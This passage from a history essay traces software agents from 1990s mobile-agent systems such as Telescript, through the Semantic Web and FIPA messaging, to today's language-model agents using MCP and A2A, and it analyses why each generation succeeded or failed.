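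Carzaniga and colleagues also doubted that agents needed to choose their own routes. They found few tasks in which the answer from one site determined where to go next, and in those few, it was hard to program an agent to choose without involving the user.

### One framework for many tasks

A technology can spread without being indispensable. Chris Rygaard, whose company sold a mobile-agent system called Jumping Beans, told Milojicic that object-oriented programming had become standard without a "killer application", a single use that made everyone want it.

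Gray and colleagues defended mobile agents in a similar way. They listed six strengths, including saving bandwidth, and argued that no other technique had all six. In their example, soldiers watched a building for suspected terrorists while agents searched military databases, and the agents kept working when a soldier's wireless link failed. If a soldier reported seeing a suspect, headquarters could send photographs of possible matches, and a program for choosing between them, to a device that had never needed such a program before. Ordinary software could do each of these jobs, but each would need a different combination of techniques.

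This is a good argument for an army, which has many such jobs and controls all the computers, but a weaker one for a developer with one job, who has to adopt a whole new system to get one feature. At a discussion among mobile-agent researchers in Zurich in September 2000, Gian Pietro Picco complained that most systems tried to solve ten problems at once, and that anyone who wanted "one little slice" had to install everything.

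Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002), in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, summarized the discussion: "The future of mobile agents is not specifically as mobile agents." The group wanted researchers to study all forms of mobile code and to offer separate components, so that programmers could add mobility without adopting someone else's language and security system. Some participants doubted that anyone could separate the parts so cleanly. They also noted that few researchers had measured whether mobility was worth having.

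### What a host got in return

David Kotz thought one of the biggest obstacles was giving hosts a reason to run other people's agents. He told Milojicic that he ran a web server because he wanted people to see his content, and he was willing to spend computing time on that. He had no such reason to let strangers' agents use his machine to calculate digits of pi. His group had tried to start a cooperative network in which every member would accept the others' agents, but only five people joined.

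Kotz saw two ways around this. A company might accept agents as a service to its customers, or hosts might charge for their computing time.

In *Mobile Agents*, Huhns and Singh (1997) recommended that a server offer its customers a good request language instead of running their code. A customer who sends a request specifies only what to find, so the database can choose the fastest way to search and schedule the work around its other users. It gives up that control if it runs a customer's program, which also specifies how to search. Huhns and Singh admitted that the two approaches form a continuum, because a very complex request language is much the same as a very simple programming language.

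### Security and the cost of complexity

Giovanni Vigna, who had spent years designing, building and testing mobile agents, gave ten reasons for their failure in *Mobile Agents* (2004). Four concern security: agents are hard for hosts to identify and control, can be altered by a host, cannot keep secrets from it, and resemble worms. Three more are that agents are hard to design, write and test. Another two are that hosts do not all run common software and that there is no shared language for data. The remaining reason is poor performance. Vigna does not list the hosts' lack of a motive to run the agents.

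Even identifying an agent is complicated. Vigna pointed out that different people may have written an agent, signed its code and sent it out, and that the last host it visited could have changed it. A permission system that accounted for all these parties would be very easy to misconfigure. Roth observed in *Obstacles to the Adoption of Mobile Agents* (2004) that malware was the only kind of mobile agent in widespread use.

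Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna thought security was arguably the main reason agents failed to spread. Kotz disagreed, because many uses could avoid the hardest security problems. In a closed network, for example, one organization owns both the agents and the hosts. If security had been the main obstacle, agents should have become common inside companies, but they did not.

The other difficulties on Vigna's list apply inside a company too. When a program stays on one server, its owner knows where it is and can update it. An agent may be on any of a hundred machines, running old code, after visiting other machines in an order nobody planned. If it fails, the programmer has to reconstruct that history to find the mistake.

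Petrie thought people accept security risks when a program is useful enough. His example was Microsoft Word, whose documents could contain small programs called macros. Macro viruses were a well-known danger, but people kept opening the documents.

### Seventy-two systems

Mobile agents also lacked a common platform. A list at the University of Stuttgart contained 72 mobile-agent systems in 2000, about one for every month since 1994. Carzaniga and colleagues blamed the large number on Java, which already included most of what a simple system needed. Few of the systems added anything new, and in several ways they were less advanced than Telescript. Aglets, for example, had no built-in limits on the resources an agent could use.

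Shops had little reason to install any of these systems until customers used it, and customers had little reason to write agents that no shop would accept. A single standard might not have solved this problem, since Telescript had few users even though a dozen large companies backed it. Carzaniga and colleagues could not tell whether poor technology had held back applications or the lack of applications had held back the technology.

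### Cheaper bandwidth

Petrie argued that General Magic had assumed bandwidth would stay too valuable to waste on messages. As networks got faster, he said, supporters kept moving their argument to the slower connections at the edge, which were getting faster too.

PersonaLink failed while most people online still used slow modems, when saving traffic should have been most useful. Falling prices therefore cannot explain its failure, although they did make mobile agents less useful in later years.

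The most important reason roaming programs did not spread was that hosts had no motive to run them. This was true at every connection speed, and perfect security would not have changed it. It also helps explain which kinds of mobile code succeeded.

### The parts that spread separately

Carzaniga and colleagues distinguished four ways to bring a program together with the data it needs:

| Method | What crosses the network | Whose computer does the work | Examples |
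|---|---|---|---|
| Client and server | A request and a reply | The server's | Web pages, web interfaces for programs |
| Code on demand | Code, from server to user | The user's | JavaScript |
| Remote evaluation | Code, from user to server | The server's | Database queries, cloud computing |
| Mobile agent | Code, data and usually the point of execution | Each host's in turn | Telescript, D'Agents |

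Code on demand was by far the most successful of the three approaches that move code. Web browsers began running Java applets in 1995, but JavaScript, a simpler language designed for web pages, became much more widely used. By 2007 Google's email, calendar and word processor all sent large JavaScript programs to the browser. A person who opens such a page runs a stranger's code, as a Telescript host did, but has a reason to provide the computing because they want the result. The site also saves money, because each new visitor supplies another computer to run the code.

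Remote evaluation remained a specialist technique until hosts began to charge for it. In 2006 Amazon started renting out virtual machines, which are software imitations of whole computers. Customers could send almost any program to a data center and pay for the time it used, much as Kotz had suggested. Jeff Bradshaw and Colin Harrison had also nearly predicted this in Zurich. They expected software authors to send programs to a service provider's computers, where people would use them over the Internet.

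Data centers even have strong mobility. Since 2003, operators have been able to move a running virtual machine to other hardware with its memory and exact point of execution. However, the operator decides when it moves, usually to balance load or repair hardware, as in the process migration of the 1980s.

For most other purposes, programs kept sending requests. In 2000 eBay opened a web interface that let approved programs search listings and post items without reading its pages. Hundreds of other companies did the same, and each decided what programs could request. Carzaniga and colleagues wrote that Google and other central search engines had made it pointless to build a search service from mobile agents.

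The personal assistant returned on the phone with Siri, which came out of CALO, a DARPA project led by the Californian research institute SRI International. Apple added Siri to the iPhone in 2011. It turned spoken requests into calls to web services, such as one for booking restaurants, so it could act for its user without moving to other computers. However, it could handle only the kinds of request its programmers had prepared for.

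### Pages and messages written for programs

In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed to help agents by changing the Web itself. On their Semantic Web, a page would also state its facts in a form that programs could use. Each fact would have three parts, as in this simplified description of a florist:

```
LakeRoses   is-a         Florist
LakeRoses   located-in   Chicago
LakeRoses   phone        555-0142
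```

A separate document called an ontology would define the terms and how they relate. If it stated that every florist is a shop, an agent looking for shops in Chicago could find LakeRoses even though the florist's page never used the word "shop". In the proposal's main example, a family's agents arrange medical appointments by combining a doctor's prescription, an insurer's list of clinics and the clinics' free times.

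Five years later, Berners-Lee and colleagues conceded that the idea was still "largely unrealised". *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to incentives. Describing pages and keeping the descriptions up to date was expensive, and nobody had a business model that paid for it. The florist would do the work, but the agent's user would benefit. Programs that reasoned by strict logic also handled the Web's errors and contradictions badly.

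In 2011 several search companies introduced a smaller version called Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for things such as products, prices and reviews. It succeeded because sites that used it could get their prices and ratings displayed in search results. By 2016 more than 31% of web pages used it, according to Petrova and colleagues.

Other researchers tried to standardize the messages between agents. KQML, from the early 1990s, and the language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) labelled each message with the act it performed, such as informing, requesting or proposing. The receiving agent could use the label to distinguish a price stated as a fact from an offer or a question.

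FIPA also defined each act in terms of what the agents believed. To "inform" another agent of a fact was to try to make it believe that fact. An agent could do this only if it believed the fact itself and did not think the other already had a view on it. In 1998 Munindar Singh objected that nobody can check what a program believes, so nobody could test whether an agent obeyed the standard. A dishonest shop's agent could send correctly formed messages quoting prices it "knew" were false.

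Several research groups built working systems with FIPA's standards. The standards fitted the open Web badly because web servers normally treat each request separately, while FIPA's agents held long conversations and relied on special directory and management services. In an experiment called Agentcities, even agents that followed the standards needed further private agreements before they could work together, because the standards fixed the form of a message but not the meaning of terms such as "price" or "delivery".

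### What language-model agents restored

A language model can find the phone number on the florist's ordinary page without any extra work from the florist. It can also interpret descriptions of services its developers have never seen. This removed much of the need for ontologies and for the detailed agreements that FIPA's agents required. Language models also let agents choose their next step based on what they had just found, which Carzaniga and colleagues had considered very hard to program.

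Agents with that judgment still don't roam, so limited reasoning cannot be the main reason that mobile agents failed. Petrova and colleagues argue that the main weakness of earlier agents was their limited reasoning rather than the network, which may be true of the Semantic Web.

Large models are also much harder to move than a Telescript agent. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is about a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 Mbps. The record of an agent's work so far is only text and could easily be sent to another computer that runs the same model. Some coding tools let a user move a session between a data center and a laptop this way, but the user decides whether to move it and already has access to both computers.

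### One exchange through MCP

Most agents therefore stay where they are and use tools. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an AI application to outside services. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after it, MCP was originally meant to let one application communicate with a program on the same computer. Companies soon began using it over the Internet.

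Suppose a user asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Chicago next Friday, and an airline runs an MCP server. The exchange goes like this:

1. The assistant's application requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs it needs.
2. The application gives these descriptions to the language model along with the user's request.
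3. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs. The application may check with the user before it sends the call.
4. The server runs its own code and returns the result.
5. The application adds the result to the text the model is working from, and the model either answers the user or makes another call.

In simplified form, the call in step 3 might be:

```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_flights",
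            "arguments": {"from": "Boston",
                          "to": "Chicago",
                          "date": "2026-12-11"}}}
```

This is a remote procedure call, which White wanted mobile agents to replace. In Telescript, the user's agent would have travelled to the airline's computer and met the airline's agent there.

| | Telescript meeting | MCP call |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user's agent runs | On the airline's computer | On a computer run by the user or an AI company |
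| How the agent finds the service | It names a class of place or visits a directory | A user or developer usually connects the service beforehand |
| How the two sides understand each other | Programmers agree on the procedures in advance | The model interprets a description in English |
| How the service identifies the owner | The engines check the agent's authority | The application presents proof that the user has logged in |
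| What a further question costs | No network traffic | Another request and reply, which the model has to read |
| Who pays for the agent's own computing | The host, unless it charges | The user or the AI company |

An MCP exchange can also continue while the user is offline. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes a feature called Tasks for long-running work. The server returns a "handle", and the application can disconnect and use the handle later to collect the result. White's shopping agent could also work while its user was offline, waiting at the warehouse for a lower price. But his agent carried its own instructions for waiting, whereas an MCP user can wait for a price only if the shop offers a tool for it.

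The problem of repeated calls has also returned. An agent that deletes 100 old files with a tool that handles one at a time needs 202 messages, as in White's example, and the model has to process each result. In November 2025 Anthropic suggested that the model write a short program to make the calls and return only what the model needs. In its example, this reduced the text the model had to process from 150,000 tokens, or pieces of words, to 2,000. White had also wanted to replace a series of calls with a program, but the program Anthropic described normally runs in a sandbox that the agent's operator controls, so other operators don't have to host it.

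A major revision in July 2026 made MCP more like the ordinary Web. In earlier versions, the client and server began with an opening exchange of messages, according to Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP*, and the server then had to keep track of each client. In the new version, every request is self-contained, so any of a company's servers can answer it. FIPA's long conversations had the same mismatch with the Web as the earlier versions of MCP.

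### Agents that talk to other agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a whole task to another. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), A2A was announced on 9 April 2025 and transferred that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. An agent lists its skills in a file called an Agent Card at a standard address on its website. Another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. For example, a traveller's agent might ask an airline's agent to rebook a cancelled trip, then answer questions about which flights the traveller would accept. Both agents stay on their own computers, so A2A resembles Telescript's "connect" more than its "meet". The cards serve part of the purpose of Dartmouth's yellow pages, but an agent still has to know which website to check.

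Both protocols have grown quickly. MCP's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure at more than 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same kit every time they rebuild a program, so the number of developers is far smaller. More than 150 organizations supported A2A by April, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that companies use it in supply chains and financial services. These figures come from the protocols' backers, and an organization can support a standard without using it much. Still, Google,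 Microsoft and Amazon have all built A2A into their cloud platforms, whereas PersonaLink never had a second commercial network to connect to.

### The same programme or only the same word

Petrova and colleagues see the work on agents from the 1990s to the present as one continuous effort. They say each generation relied on a different part of the system to establish meaning. FIPA relied on the platform that agents ran on, the Semantic Web on the data, and today's developers on the model. They argue that this difference explains each generation's problems. The account fits prompt injection well, since an agent that can interpret any text can also take instructions from it. But Petrova and colleagues worked out the pattern after most of these problems were known, so it has not yet been put to a hard test.

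There is weaker evidence for their claim that MCP and A2A were a direct response to the failures of FIPA and the Semantic Web. They themselves trace MCP to a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2023 to let its models call functions, while MCP's specification credits a protocol that connects code editors to tools for programming languages. The designers may have avoided FIPA's mistakes simply by copying what already worked on the Web.

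Kotz remarked that only an accident of naming had joined the two groups of agent researchers. His remark supports the view that "agent" is just a convenient word that different people have used for different things, which is largely right about mobile agents. Hardly anything in a language-model agent comes from Telescript or D'Agents, and the systems researchers' ideas did better in browsers and data centers, where nobody calls the programs agents.

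This argument is much less convincing for the AI researchers' work. The Internet Softbot took a goal in its user's terms, chose a service from a library of descriptions, called it, and used the result to plan its next step. An assistant using MCP does the same, but with a language model instead of a logical planner and English descriptions instead of handwritten formal ones. The two programs have the same purpose and divide the work in the same way, though this doesn't prove that anyone copied the Softbot.
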